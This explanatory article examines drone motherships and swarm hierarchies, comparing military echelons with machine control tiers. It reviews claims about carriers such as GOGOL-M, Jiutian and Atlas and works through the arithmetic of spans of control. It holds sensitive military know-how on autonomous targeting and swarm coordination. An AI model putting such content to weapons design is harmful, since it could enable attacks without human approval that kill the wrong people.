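# Drone motherships, swarms of swarms and the delegation of command to machines

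## What are a drone mothership, a swarm of swarms and a military echelon?

A drone mothership, or carrier drone, is an uncrewed vehicle that transports smaller drones and releases them, usually near where they will work. Motherships are usually built to extend the smaller drones' range. By late September 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were using the cheap Molniya-2 drone as a carrier to extend the reach of small attack drones beyond 25 kilometres. A carrier may or may not command the drones it releases, and most confusion about motherships comes from assuming that it does.

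A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each drone. A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives the example of Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics. An external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones, so the drones made no decisions themselves.

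A swarm of swarms is several swarms, often of different types, under a common controller. For example, one group of drones might carry cameras, a second explosives and a third radio equipment. Each group has a group controller, the software that assigns tasks to its drones. A fleet controller, also known as an orchestrator, sits above the three groups and turns a human order into tasks for them. Each level of control is a tier, counted from the single drone upward. An intermediate tier is any tier between the human who gives the order and the drones that carry it out.

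This looks just like an army on a diagram, but whether it resembles one in other ways depends on what the levels of an army do.

### An order on its way down

Armies call their levels of command echelons. The U.S. Department of War's *Military Units* gives these figures for four of them in the U.S. Army:

| Unit | Usual commander | Made up of | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Colonel | 3 or more battalions | 3,000 to 5,000 |
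| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 3 to 5 companies | up to 1,000 |
| Company | Captain | 3 to 5 platoons | 60 to 200 |
| Platoon | Lieutenant | 2 to 4 squads | up to 44 |

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to keep the enemy from crossing a river for two days. The colonel first has to interpret the order. If its purpose is to protect forces assembling behind the river, she can concentrate on the two bridges and ignore most of the bank. She divides the work by sending one battalion to each bridge and keeping a third in reserve. She assigns resources, such as engineers to the northern bridge and most of the artillery to the southern one. She sets limits by banning fire into the town on the far bank and requiring her approval before anyone blows up the northern bridge. Then she reports her plan to the division, and later its progress.

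The lieutenant colonel at the northern bridge repeats this process with his companies, each captain does the same with her platoons, and eventually a lieutenant tells a squad to dig in beside a particular culvert. The colonel's order did not mention that culvert. Each echelon added something that the one above had not decided and often could not have known.

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists four purposes of an order: to give guidance, assign tasks, allocate resources and delegate authority. Delegated authority lets the lieutenant colonel give his own orders, but the manual attaches two conditions to it. Commanders reserve some decisions for themselves, as the colonel did with the northern bridge. They can also delegate authority but not responsibility, so the lieutenant colonel answers to the colonel for how he used his authority, and she remains answerable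 for what he did with it.

Commanders can adjust this structure. According to USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, a corps commander, two levels above a brigade, may move a battalion or a whole brigade from one division to another when the situation calls for it.

### How many subordinates one commander can direct

The span of control is the number of subordinates that one commander directs. Limits on it explain why armies have so many levels. A brigade of three battalions, each with three companies of three platoons, contains 27 platoons; with five units at every level, it contains 125. The colonel who commands the brigade could not talk to 125 platoon leaders, so she talks to three to five battalion commanders, who do the same with their company commanders. Without the company level, each battalion commander would have to direct 9 to 25 platoons in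 person.

Civilian emergency services use similar numbers. *NIMS Management*, training material from the U.S. disaster agency FEMA, recommends five subordinates per supervisor and gives three to seven as the normal range, but notes that incidents often need a quite different ratio.

The evidence for a span of five is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998), a study for the U.S. Army Research Institute, traced the number to 1950s psychology. George Miller had estimated that people can attend to about seven items at once, and other research had found that groups of five were the most cohesive. Management consultants speculated that both reflected a fixed limit on how much information a person can process. Research from the late 1970s undercut this idea by finding that people can handle far more when tasks are standardised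 and alike and communication is clear.

Ford and colleagues therefore treated the number of subordinates as one of many influences on a commander's workload, which they grouped into seven factors: the tasks, the structure of the organisation, the complexity of the environment, how long the unit has worked together, its technology, its people, and the outside bodies it must deal with. They then interviewed 55 officers, who found the list a useful way to talk about the problem. The interviews gathered opinions about past missions, so they do not yield a better number than five, but the study makes it hard to believe in any single number and even harder to apply one based on people to software.

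### Telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them the how

Orders go out of date. If the enemy turns up at an unmarked ford, the lieutenant colonel can't use the instructions he was given about the bridge, and he may have no radio contact with the brigade. He can still rely on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. If he knows that the purpose was to protect the forces assembling in the rear, he knows to cover the ford.

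In the U.S. Army, a commander's intent also sets the limits within which a subordinate may improvise, and it has to be short enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. Each commander's intent must fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, so the captain at the bridge should know what both her battalion commander and the colonel want.

Mission command builds on this by having commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. It descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which German regulations codified in 1888. The manual's best illustration is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could get. Grant declined to draw up a plan of campaign, leaving Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's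 plan as soon as possible. Sherman sent it within the week and restated Grant's purpose in his own words, which can help a commander check that a subordinate has understood.

Not everyone in the U.S. military thinks this is the right default. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) object that the Army had turned one way of commanding into a philosophy of command. They complain that it starts from "delegate as much as possible" when commanders have to work out the level at which to decide. They argue that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions. They also argue that good judgment is rare, so pushing decisions down hands many of them to mediocre officers, and that modern sensors and communications can now keep a distant commander with better judgment informed. For example, the crew of Apollo 13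 could not work out by themselves how to build the air filter they needed, but engineers on the ground could.

They propose assigning each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time. High strategic stakes and difficult problems favor control at a higher level, while the need for fast decisions, bad communications and a large number of simultaneous operations favor control at a lower one.

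Two years later the Army's doctrine had moved some way towards them. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* announced that the new manual would bring back the older term "command and control" and clarify what "mission command" meant. The manual calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation", and it lists air assaults and river crossings among the operations that may need tighter control because many units must act in step. If the brigade in the example were attacking across its river instead of defending it, the colonel would probably give her battalions much less discretion.

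Hill and Niemi expected full automation to arrive first at the lowest tactical levels, where machines would coordinate faster than any person could usefully intervene. Meaningful control would then move up the hierarchy, the opposite of what mission command intends. They offered no data for this forecast. Still, it illustrates how a machine hierarchy can be highly decentralised for the machines but highly centralised for the humans, which the diagram of a swarm of swarms does not show.

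### What a larger drone can do for smaller ones

A larger drone can do four different things for smaller ones, and the word "mothership" covers all of them.

It can carry them, which is transport.

A mothership can relay signals for smaller drones. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. They lose their radio link at long range or close to the ground, and a larger drone overhead can restore it. DroneDJ reported a Ukrainian soldier's account of a "queen" that circles high above about ten FPV drones and repeats their signal. Human operators fly the small drones, which depend on the queen but don't take orders from it, just as an infantry company depends on its radio mast. The War Zone's *FPV Drone Motherships That Also Relay Their Signals Offer Huge Advantages* points out that the small drones become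 useless if somebody shoots the relay down.

A carrier can also choose when to release its load, though having a release mechanism does not mean that it does. *Design of an Aerial-Launch FPV Drone System* (2026) describes a carrier that holds its FPV drones with a single hook and a limit stop, and a remote pilot, a timer or a program can open a hook of that kind. When software picks the moment, it decides where the small drone starts and how much battery it has left for the attack. If the small drone is programmed to attack the first vehicle it finds, releasing it amounts to starting an attack. Even then, the carrier has not told the small drone what to do, because someone else settled that before take-off.

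Finally, the larger drone can give the smaller ones tasks: this one searches the treeline, those two follow the truck. Only this is command.

Strictly speaking, no machine can hold command, because the definition that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take from NATO and other international usage makes it an authority vested in "an individual of the armed forces". But a machine can do the work that goes with that authority, which is to assign missions and tasks to subordinates. That work doesn't require a carrier. A fleet controller may run on a computer in a truck and direct drones that took off from a field, while a large carrier may direct none of the dozen drones under its wings.

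### Recursive delegation and a test for it

Delegation is recursive when whoever receives authority may pass part of it to others, who may do the same. The colonel, the lieutenant colonel and the captain at the river are an example. Delegation is not recursive when a single controller assigns a task to each drone in a swarm, even a swarm of a thousand, because the drones do not pass any authority on.

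*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes a machine version, which Scharre called hierarchical control, as one of several possible structures for a swarm. "Squad" level software controls the individual drones, higher-level controllers control the squads, "and so on". The structure is recursive because the same rule applies again at each level, and the rule sets no limit on the number of levels.

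Three questions establish whether a given system works like this.

1. Does the upper machine choose tasks for the lower one?
2. May the lower machine task others in turn?
3. Does either do so without a human confirming?

The answer to all three questions must be yes for a system to qualify. A machine that only forwards tasks a person has chosen fails the first, and the single controller with its thousand drones fails the second. The third excludes machines that only propose actions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which the drones recommend actions and a human supervisor approves or rejects them.

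The third question uses the word "either", so a system can pass even if a human approves the tasks at one level. For example, the answer is yes if an officer approves every task the fleet controller issues to the groups, but the group controllers then task their drones freely.

The FPV mothership fails the test because it assigns no tasks. As The War Zone describes the concept, the larger drone delivers the small ones, relays their signals and perhaps spots targets for them, while pilots on the ground choose the targets and fly the attacks. The answer to the first question is therefore no, and the other two do not apply. The answer would still be no if software chose when to release the small drones.

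A case from computer games passes. Scharre reports that researchers working on real-time strategy games, in which players manoeuvre whole armies at once, built software agents in three layers. The top layer made the overall plan, such as when to attack. The middle layer manoeuvred several squads and gave them their tasks, and the bottom layer handled tactics and coordination among the individual units of a squad. So the upper machine chooses tasks, and the lower one directs others in turn. Scharre mentions no human who approves anything between the layers, so on his description the answer to the third question is yes. The case shows that software can be arranged this way, but a game has no jammed radios or real casualties, so it is little evidence of how such an arrangement would hold up in a war.

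Small changes to the design would reverse this conclusion. Scharre notes that people or machines could fill any of the three layers, and that the layers need not all work alike. If a human officer filled the middle layer, no machine would give orders to another machine that commands. Alternatively, software could fill the middle layer while the units at the bottom coordinate as starlings do, each reacting to its neighbours. The middle layer would then assign tasks to the squad, but no unit in the squad would assign tasks to another, so the delegation would end after one step.

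## What do existing drone carriers decide for themselves?

Existing drone carriers decide very little for themselves. In almost every known case, a person picks the target, either before take-off or through the small drone's camera in flight. The carrier supplies transport, a better radio link or both. Claims of greater autonomy come mostly from manufacturers and state media, and no outsider has checked them.

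Some decisions that seem to be a carrier's are made by the drones it releases. A small drone that recognises a parked bomber and dives at it is following its own software, not orders from another machine. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes a similar case, Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025. The drones were fairly autonomous, but their carriers were trucks that made no decisions. The trucks brought 117 quadcopters close to the bases inside wooden sheds, and the drivers did not know what they were carrying. Ukrainian pilots then flew the drones remotely. Whenever a signal failed, software on the drone took over and steered for points on the bombers that it had learned from images.

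### Carriers for drones with human pilots

Ukraine had drone carriers at the front by the spring of 2025. Euromaidan Press, summarising a Forbes article, described fixed-wing and multi-rotor models that carried one, two, four or six FPV drones. Ukraine's minister for digital transformation said that the six-drone model also relayed the FPV drones' signals. The Russian state news agency TASS, which had little reason to overstate the carriers' reach, put it at about 40 kilometres behind Russian lines.

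A commander in Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Forbes that the most promising improvement would be a "lock-on-target" feature. With this feature, a pilot usually marks the target and the software tracks it during the final approach, so a person would still choose the target.

More than a year later the Ukrainian carriers were still partly experimental. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister said that front-line units were actively testing them but declined to call them a decisive weapon, according to Adevărul's *Bărci, avioane, roboți. Cum a transformat Ucraina orice vehicul într-o "navă-mamă"*, which retells reporting by Business Insider.

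Stormbird, one of the newer models, can stay up for more than 24 hours, carry a small attack drone and relay signals. Its developer says Ukrainian units already use it against Russian targets, according to UNN's *Ukraine has received a new Stormbird strike drone for precision attacks*. The article also says analysts thought Stormbird could scout, release an FPV drone and keep in contact with it on a single flight, but it does not describe a mission in which this happened.

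Another new model, the Chomga, carries up to three attack drones with one-kilogram warheads. UA.News' *Ukrspetsdroneprom Unveils New "Chomga" Drone* reports that its developers gave up on using it regularly as a relay because it is too vulnerable at low speed, and put the relay on a tethered balloon instead. They were still negotiating with military units over a first combat trial.

Censor.NET's *Can launch more UAVs directly from platform* (2026) describes a seagoing drone carrier, the MV11, an uncrewed boat that Ukraine showed in August 2026. It can carry 2,200 kilograms of cargo, stay at sea for a week, and launch and support other drones far from shore. This support includes fuel and equipment for other boats, but nobody has claimed that it includes giving orders.

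Russia has used versions of the fixed-wing Orlan and Molniya drones as carriers since at least August 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, as cited by Adevărul. Adevărul also says Russia was the first to exploit the idea in the air, which is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's use of carriers in spring 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) places Molniya-2 carriers in the Kupyansk, Lyman, Pokrovsk and Novopavlivka sectors of the front. The Molniya is a mass-produced drone made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometres.

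Reports of Russian carriers operating much deeper behind the front have weaker support. In January 2026 Russian drones hit vehicles on a highway tens of kilometres behind the lines, and a Russian military blogger guessed that carriers had brought some of the drones. The Institute for the Study of War considers this possible but attributes most of the extra range to Starlink satellite terminals, which let pilots steer cheap drones from far away. SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February.

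Later that month a much larger carrier appeared, the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that normally flies a route uploaded before launch and explodes at the end of it. On 17 February Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, published a video of a Shahed releasing an FPV drone over the Sumy region. According to him, each Shahed carries two FPV drones (SOFX, *Russian Shahed Drones Now Deploying FPV Drones as Airborne Motherships, Video Confirms*, 2026). After release, the small drones fly to an area with good mobile coverage, and operators inside Russia steer them to their targets over Ukrainian phone networks, using Ukrainian SIM cards. They can stay in the air for up to 45 minutes.

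If this is right, the Shahed does not relay the signals itself, because the phone company's masts do. The video is good evidence for the release, but the claim about steering rests on Beskrestnov's word alone. He was arguing for limits on SIM card sales at the time, so he had a reason to stress that claim. But for two weeks he had been publishing photographs of crashed Russian drones with FPV mounting brackets, and he had warned of such carriers before the video appeared.

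The brackets were on the Molniya and the Gerbera, another cheap fixed-wing drone. In TASS's *Use of Gerbera drone carrier to ensure operations deep behind Ukrainian lines*, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin proposes combining the Gerbera's range of several hundred kilometres with its mesh network, in which every drone relays signals for the others. He assumes a pilot will fly the small drones and launch the next if one misses. Russian forces have since put mesh modems on Molniya drones too, according to UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones*. Signals in a mesh don't have to pass through the carrier or any other particular drone.

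Kuzyakin also explained why carriers had not become common. A mistake in preparing a carrier means losing the carrier and everything on it, rather than a single FPV drone. Carriers are also slower, easier to see on radar and harder to launch unnoticed, and they usually navigate by GPS, which jamming has made useless along much of the front.

His last objection concerns radio. An FPV drone needs two channels, one for control and one for video. If it flies through a carrier, it needs two channels between itself and the carrier and two more between the carrier and the ground, so six drones in the air at once would need 24, plus the carrier's own. The number grows linearly, not exponentially as Kuzyakin says, but 24 channels is still a lot to find on a jammed front. The Typhoon commander had the same trouble with analogue video, because every drone needs its own frequency. A carrier that assigned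 tasks to its drones itself could do without most of the traffic to the ground, which is a practical reason to build one.

### The S-100 test of November 2026

The most recent carrier test used the Camcopter S-100, an uncrewed helicopter made by Schiebel of Austria. It weighs up to 200 kilograms at take-off, and several navies buy it. In *Schiebel demonstrates S-100 'mothership' role for small drone operations*, Singsit (2026) reported on 19 November that Schiebel and OSIRIS Poland had tried the helicopter as a launch platform and communications relay for a smaller drone.

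The S-100 took off with one small, fast camera drone, the HSCD-1, and released it in forward flight. An operator then flew the HSCD-1, while the S-100 relayed his control signals to it and sent back the camera picture. Chip.pl's *Polacy pomogli Austriakom zrobić coś niezwykłego. Wojskowi już zacierają ręce* (2026) notes that the companies did not say how far the small drone flew after release, how well the link resisted jamming, or whether the S-100 could handle several drones at once. The HSCD-1 was unarmed and intercepted nothing. Schiebel's head called the test a proof of concept.

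InternetUA's *В Австрії випробували запуск дрона з безпілотного гелікоптера-ретранслятора* (2026) says of the same test that the small drone continued in "independent flight" after separation. The phrase is accurate in that the drone was no longer attached to the helicopter, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no one was flying it. Much of the reported autonomy of carriers may come from similar wording.

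Both companies are interested parties, but their claim is modest. A helicopter that can lift 50 kilograms should easily carry a small drone and a radio.

### GOGOL-M and targets chosen before launch

GOGOL-M, a fixed-wing carrier made by the Ukrainian start-up Strategy Force Solutions, flies without a pilot. It has a wingspan of about six metres and carries two FPV attack drones. According to a company representative cited in *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops 'mother ship UAV' with 300 km range* (Rozouvan, 2025), the carrier can travel about 300 kilometres before releasing the drones, which then fly another 10 to 20 kilometres by themselves.

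People on the ground make the main decisions. Before launch they set the route, altitude, target and method of attack, and supply images of the target. In the air, an autopilot called SmartPilot works out its position without GPS, largely by comparing camera images with satellite pictures. Near the end of the route the carrier releases the small drones, whose software looks for something that matches the target and attacks it. In Litnarovych and Frolova's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes*, one operator compares the work to a video game, saying that he sets the waypoints, chooses the targets and watches.

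So the software decides how to reach the target, whether the object in view is that target, and when to dive. These decisions are serious because a wrong match could kill the wrong people, but they all carry out a choice that somebody made before take-off.

The company also says that the drones can fly ambush missions, in which they land, wait for a convoy or a returning aircraft, and then attack without further instructions. The operator can't select a particular convoy before it appears, and can at most specify a place and a type of vehicle, so the software picks the specific target. The statement that "the target is defined before the launch" may still be accurate for such a mission, but only in the sense that the operator has defined where to attack and what type of vehicle.

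Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, confirmed that GOGOL-M had flown in combat and that its FPV drones had found and attacked targets autonomously. Brave1 is not neutral, because it exists to promote Ukrainian defence companies, including the maker of GOGOL-M. Litnarovych and Frolova note that nobody had independently verified the drones in combat footage.

The published accounts also disagree on details. Militarnyi's *Attacking Enemy With FPV Drones* gives 100 kilometres as the farthest the carrier can fly out and still return for reuse. Army Technology describes it as the distance over which the government confirmed that the carrier had transported its drones, which would mean that the 300-kilometre figure comes only from the company. Militarnyi says the laser sensor maps the terrain, while Rozouvan says it serves only as a rangefinder. These differences suggest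 that most of the reporting goes back to a few conversations with the same company in May 2025.

None of these accounts describes the carrier choosing between its two drones, or spotting a target with its own cameras and sending a drone after it. Rozouvan attributes "autonomous targeting" to the carrier, so its software may check that it has reached the right place before it releases a drone. That would be a decision about release, but the answer to the first of the three questions about delegation is still no for GOGOL-M, because the carrier does not choose its drones' tasks.

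### Jiutian, the largest carrier

China's Jiutian is about as big as a business jet. Its developer, the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), first flew it in December 2025. BGR's *China's First 'Flying Aircraft Carrier' Just Completed Its Test Flight* gives AVIC's figures: a wingspan of 25 metres, a take-off weight of 16 tonnes, a payload of six tonnes, 12 hours in the air, a ferry range of 7,000 kilometres and room for 100 drones.

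Jiutian's 7,000-kilometre range is a ferry range, the distance it can cover when flying between airfields, usually with as much fuel and as little cargo as possible. With a full load it would presumably fly much less far, though articles about Jiutian tend to describe 100 drones arriving 7,000 kilometres away. The number of drones is also uncertain, because it would depend on which drone AVIC put inside. Six tonnes shared among 100 drones leaves 60 kilograms for each, including racks.

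Jiutian's release of a swarm is still a concept. Dir.bg's *Гигантският дрон-майка на Китай направи първия си полет (видео)* says that AVIC presented the idea of Jiutian launching dozens of small drones for scouting, electronic warfare or attack, and that flight tests should show what the aircraft can do. The article also lists signal relay as a possible role. A much smaller Chinese carrier has got further. Murray and Dominguez, in *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV ‘mothership’*, describe a company video in which it releases small drones in flight, apparently four.

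By April 2026, El Español's *Así es 'Jiutian', la nave nodriza autónoma de China* had called Jiutian a "flying command centre". The article supports this by pointing to the bays along the fuselage, but their hinged panels are a mechanism for releasing the drones in a coordinated way. It cites no test in which Jiutian assigned a drone a task, and it does not say who or what would select the targets.

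AVIC first showed Jiutian at Airshow China in 2024. The next show runs from 7 to 13 December 2026, according to Global Times' *Bayi Aerobatic Team arrives in Zhuhai* (2026), so newer claims may follow soon.

### Gremlins and the problem of getting drones back

Several years earlier, the United States tried the harder task of launching small jet drones from a large aircraft and catching them again in mid-air, so that each could fly about 20 missions. DARPA began this programme, called Gremlins, in 2015, and its drone, the X-61A, first flew in November 2019. After several failed recovery attempts, a C-130 transport caught an X-61A in October 2021 with a device towed on a cable, and the crew brought the drone aboard. DARPA had originally wanted four recoveries in half an hour.

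Gremlins used a crewed C-130, so it was a precursor to the drone mothership more than an example of one. The hardest task its drones performed autonomously was holding formation behind a large aircraft, which didn't involve choosing targets or giving orders.

Today's carriers mostly avoid the problem of recovery by releasing drones that do not come back. Some proposed designs do recover their drones. *This Russian military drone carries six wired spy copters and retrieves them* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a Russian patent for a carrier that keeps six small reconnaissance drones on wires. The wires limit how far the drones can fly, but they also remove the risk of radio jamming and the need for radio channels or a mid-air catch.

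### Atlas, with many drones and few tiers

Atlas, from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), launches its drones from ground vehicles, not from a carrier drone. It belongs here because the claims about its control go well beyond those for any carrier.

Each launch vehicle, called Swarm-2, holds 48 fixed-wing drones. One person in a separate command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones at once, two launchers' worth. On 25 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed what it presented as a complete operation, described in SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. Three similar-looking targets stood in a strike zone. The system coordinated the reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle among them, opened a launcher and sent drones, which locked on to the target and hit it.

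SlashGear points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts close to them, and that nobody has verified it independently. Viewers of the film also cannot tell whether the software found the command vehicle or an engineer had entered the answer beforehand, since the two would look identical on television.

Even if the film is accurate, the hierarchy is shallow. The launchers carry and fire the drones but do not direct them. The command vehicle directs all 96 drones itself, far more than the number of people emergency services recommend that one person supervise. The drones share information, keep formation and correct for wind among themselves, but no drone gives another its mission. In Atlas, the upper machine would therefore choose tasks for the lower ones, but the lower ones could not task others in turn. It is unclear whether the person in the command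 vehicle must approve the strike.

CETC's own assessment from September 2026 is more cautious than the broadcast. Liang (2026) reports it in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article in the Global Times, another state outlet. CETC claims that China has "fully mastered" dynamic task allocation, in which software reassigns jobs as circumstances change, for large swarms of fixed-wing drones. But it says that only swarms of a single drone type work well so far. Coordination between air, ground and sea still has gaps, and adapting tactics to an enemy who fights back remains a research problem. CETC also complains that parts of the industry prefer hype to results.

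A company has little to gain from inventing its own shortcomings, so this list deserves more trust than the boasts around it. The list also matters for swarms of swarms, because a fleet controller over groups of different types needs the mixed coordination that CETC says will only "gradually become viable".

### The carriers by function

The column on release records whether software chooses the moment.

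| System | Carries | Relays | Chooses when to release | Gives tasks | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV carriers, 2025 | 1 to 6 attack drones | Some do | Not stated | No, pilots fly the attacks | A unit commander and a minister; Russian media for the reach |
| Stormbird | Attack drones or glide munitions | Yes | Not stated | Not claimed | Its developer |
| Chomga | Up to 3 attack drones | Role largely dropped | Not stated | Not claimed | Its developer |
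| Molniya-2 | A few attack drones | Possible with mesh modems | Not stated | Not claimed | Western analysts and Ukrainian soldiers |
| Shahed as carrier | 2 attack drones | No, phone networks do | Not stated | No, pilots in Russia steer | A Ukrainian adviser, with video of a release |
| Camcopter S-100 | 1 unarmed drone in the test | Yes | Not stated | No, an operator flies the drone | The two companies |
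| GOGOL-M | 2 attack drones | Not stated | Perhaps, within a preset plan | No, people set the targets | Its maker and a state cluster |
| Jiutian | Up to 100 drones claimed | Possible role | Not shown | A newspaper implies it; no test cited | Its maker |
| C-130 in Gremlins | X-61A drones | Not the aim | No, the crew did | No | DARPA |
| Atlas (ground vehicles) | 48 drones per launcher | Not stated | Claimed | Claimed | Chinese state media |

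The evidence supports the expectation that most carriers transport or relay but do not command. None of the nine carriers above Atlas has been shown to give another drone a task, and in most cases nobody claims that it has.

That silence is some evidence that the carriers cannot direct their drones in battle, because a start-up looking for contracts or a state showing off a new aircraft has reason to exaggerate and would probably mention such an ability. But the ability could also be secret. Ukraine has classified some details of GOGOL-M's missions, and there may be carriers that no one has publicised. The column on release is weaker evidence than the column on tasks, since "not stated" may only mean that no journalist asked.

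### Which claims would amount to real tasking

Atlas is the most likely example of a machine assigning a task to other machines. It did so if its software both identified the command vehicle and chose which drones to send. That would be a single step of delegation, because those drones did not pass tasks on to others.

Jiutian would be exercising command if software aboard it assigned targets or search areas to the drones it released. If officers on the ground made those assignments and Jiutian only passed them on, it would be a relay, though the term "flying command centre" could describe it in either case.

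In GOGOL-M's claimed ambush, the small drone selects its own target and no other machine gives it orders, so the ambush would not qualify as machine command. It would qualify if the carrier detected the convoy and dispatched one of its two drones. The claim is still probably the most worrying of them, and it raises hard questions about attacks without human approval.

The Chomga is a borderline case. Its reconnaissance version has a laser that marks targets up to three kilometres away for FPV drones with optical seekers. Whoever aims the laser chooses the target, so if a person aims it by remote control, the Chomga does not make that choice. If software aimed it at whatever it had recognised, the larger drone would be assigning the smaller one its target without sending it a message. UA.News does not report which arrangement the developers intend.

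Drones can also divide up targets without a commander. Scientific American describes a 2021 U.S. Air Force test in which four bombs communicated after release to decide which would hit each target. The aircraft that drops such weapons only has to deliver them. This is a reason to doubt that better software will necessarily turn carriers into commanders, since the released group may make the decisions instead.

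To show that a carrier itself assigns tasks to its drones, a trial would have to include targets that nobody had programmed in, and the developers would have to publish logs showing which machine gave each drone its task and whether a person approved. No carrier maker has released such evidence.

Such a system may appear first in air defence. The Ukrainian company General Cherry told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's General Cherry plans interceptor UAV launches from UAVs, motherships*, that it hoped to show battlefield results with carrier-launched interceptors by the end of 2026. Schiebel and OSIRIS have the same use in mind for the S-100, and the Chomga can already carry three interceptors that fly at 250 kilometres an hour. If three attackers approach a carrier that holds three interceptors, someone or something must assign each interceptor a target within seconds. One pilot could hardly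 do this, three might, and software could do it easily, although the interceptors would still have no drones of their own to command.

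## Why arrange a large swarm in tiers?

Designers arrange large swarms in tiers so that no single controller has to plan for and communicate with every drone. The drawback is that tiers require more controllers, each of which delays orders a little and can fail or be attacked. Small swarms rarely need tiers, and large ones can be organized in other ways.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Scharre lists four structures, from the most to the least centralised. Under central control, the drones report to one planner, which gives each a task. In a hierarchy, squad controllers direct the drones and higher controllers direct the squads. Under consensus, the drones exchange messages and settle on a plan by vote or auction. For example, each drone might bid the distance it would have to fly to a target, and the lowest bidder would be assigned that target. In emergent coordination, each drone follows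 simple rules for reacting to its neighbours or surroundings, as starlings do in a flock, and need not send messages.

| Structure | Speed | Quality of plan | Bandwidth | Predictability | Resistance to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Plans quickly, reacts slowly to local surprises | Good while the planner's information is current | High | Highest | Low, since every drone needs its link to the planner |
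| Hierarchy | Plans quickly, reacts faster than central control | Good, or at least good enough | High towards the top | Fairly high | Moderate, if squads can carry on alone |
| Consensus | Reacts quickly, may need several rounds to agree | Good if there is time | Low | Moderate | Moderate, since drones need links only to each other |
| Emergent coordination | Reacts fastest, may need many rounds to find a good plan | Can be excellent, but takes time | None for direct messages | Lowest | Highest, since there are no messages to jam |

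Most of these entries come from Scharre's reasoning rather than from measurements. He discusses predictability only for fully decentralised swarms, so the middle entries in that column are inferences.

Speed can mean finding a good route quickly or reacting quickly when something blocks it. An ant colony eventually finds the shortest route to food, but only after many trips, whereas a central planner with a good map could find it at once. If somebody then drops a brick on the route, the nearest ant goes around it without waiting for a new plan. Hierarchies are attractive because they could offer some of both kinds of speed. *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026), which uses a similar list of structures, also argues that a hierarchy keeps some of the coordination of central control while spreading the work.

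Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked a slightly different set of four structures by resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and how easily an operator can intervene, and concluded that none is best at everything. In their example, a force trying to overwhelm air defences might care most about resilience and speed, while one attacking soft targets might give up speed for predictability.

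### How many controllers a hierarchy needs

Suppose every controller directs b subordinates, so that b is the span of control. The top level has one controller, the next has b, the one below that b × b, and so on. With L levels of controllers there are b^L drones at the bottom, and the number of controllers is

1 + b + b^2 + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1)/(b − 1).

If each controller directs 10 subordinates, 1,000 drones need three levels of control, with 100 group controllers, 10 controllers above those and one at the top, or 111 in total. A person in the top position has 110 machine controllers between her and the drones, or 111 if she gives her order to a fleet controller in that position instead.

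If N is the number of drones and b is the span, the number of controllers is (N − 1)/(b − 1). At a span of 10, that is roughly one controller for every nine drones, however large the swarm. The controllers can be extra aircraft, programs running on some of the drones, or many programs on one computer.

The table shows how a wider span affects a swarm of 1,024 drones, a number that divides evenly in several ways. It assumes sending one order takes one unit of time and that a controller sends its orders one after another. The last column adds 20 units of planning time at each level.

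| Span | Levels of controllers | Controllers | Pairs of subordinates per controller | Wait for the last drone | Wait including planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 20 | 220 |
| 4 | 5 | 341 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 496 | 64 | 104 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 523,776 | 1,024 | 1,044 |

Widening the span from 4 to 32 removes 308 controllers and three levels. But each remaining controller has eight times as many subordinates, and the number of pairs among them that might collide or chase the same target rises from 6 to 496. If sending orders is the slow part, the last drone also waits three times as long. If planning is the slow part, the wider span is a little faster because the order passes through fewer controllers. Wide spans help even more when a controller can broadcast to all its subordinates at once. The table makes wide spans look faster than they would normally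 be, because it leaves out the extra time needed to plan for 32 subordinates instead of 4.

So the best span depends on the radio and the computer.

An expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for their study that hierarchical control works particularly well in small groups, because passing orders through squad leaders takes longer as the group grows to a hundred or a thousand robots. By the same arithmetic, this limit applies mainly when the number of levels stays fixed and each squad grows. If the designers keep the span at 10 and add a level, growing from 1,000 drones to 10,000 raises the wait from 30 units to 40, whereas under a single controller it would rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

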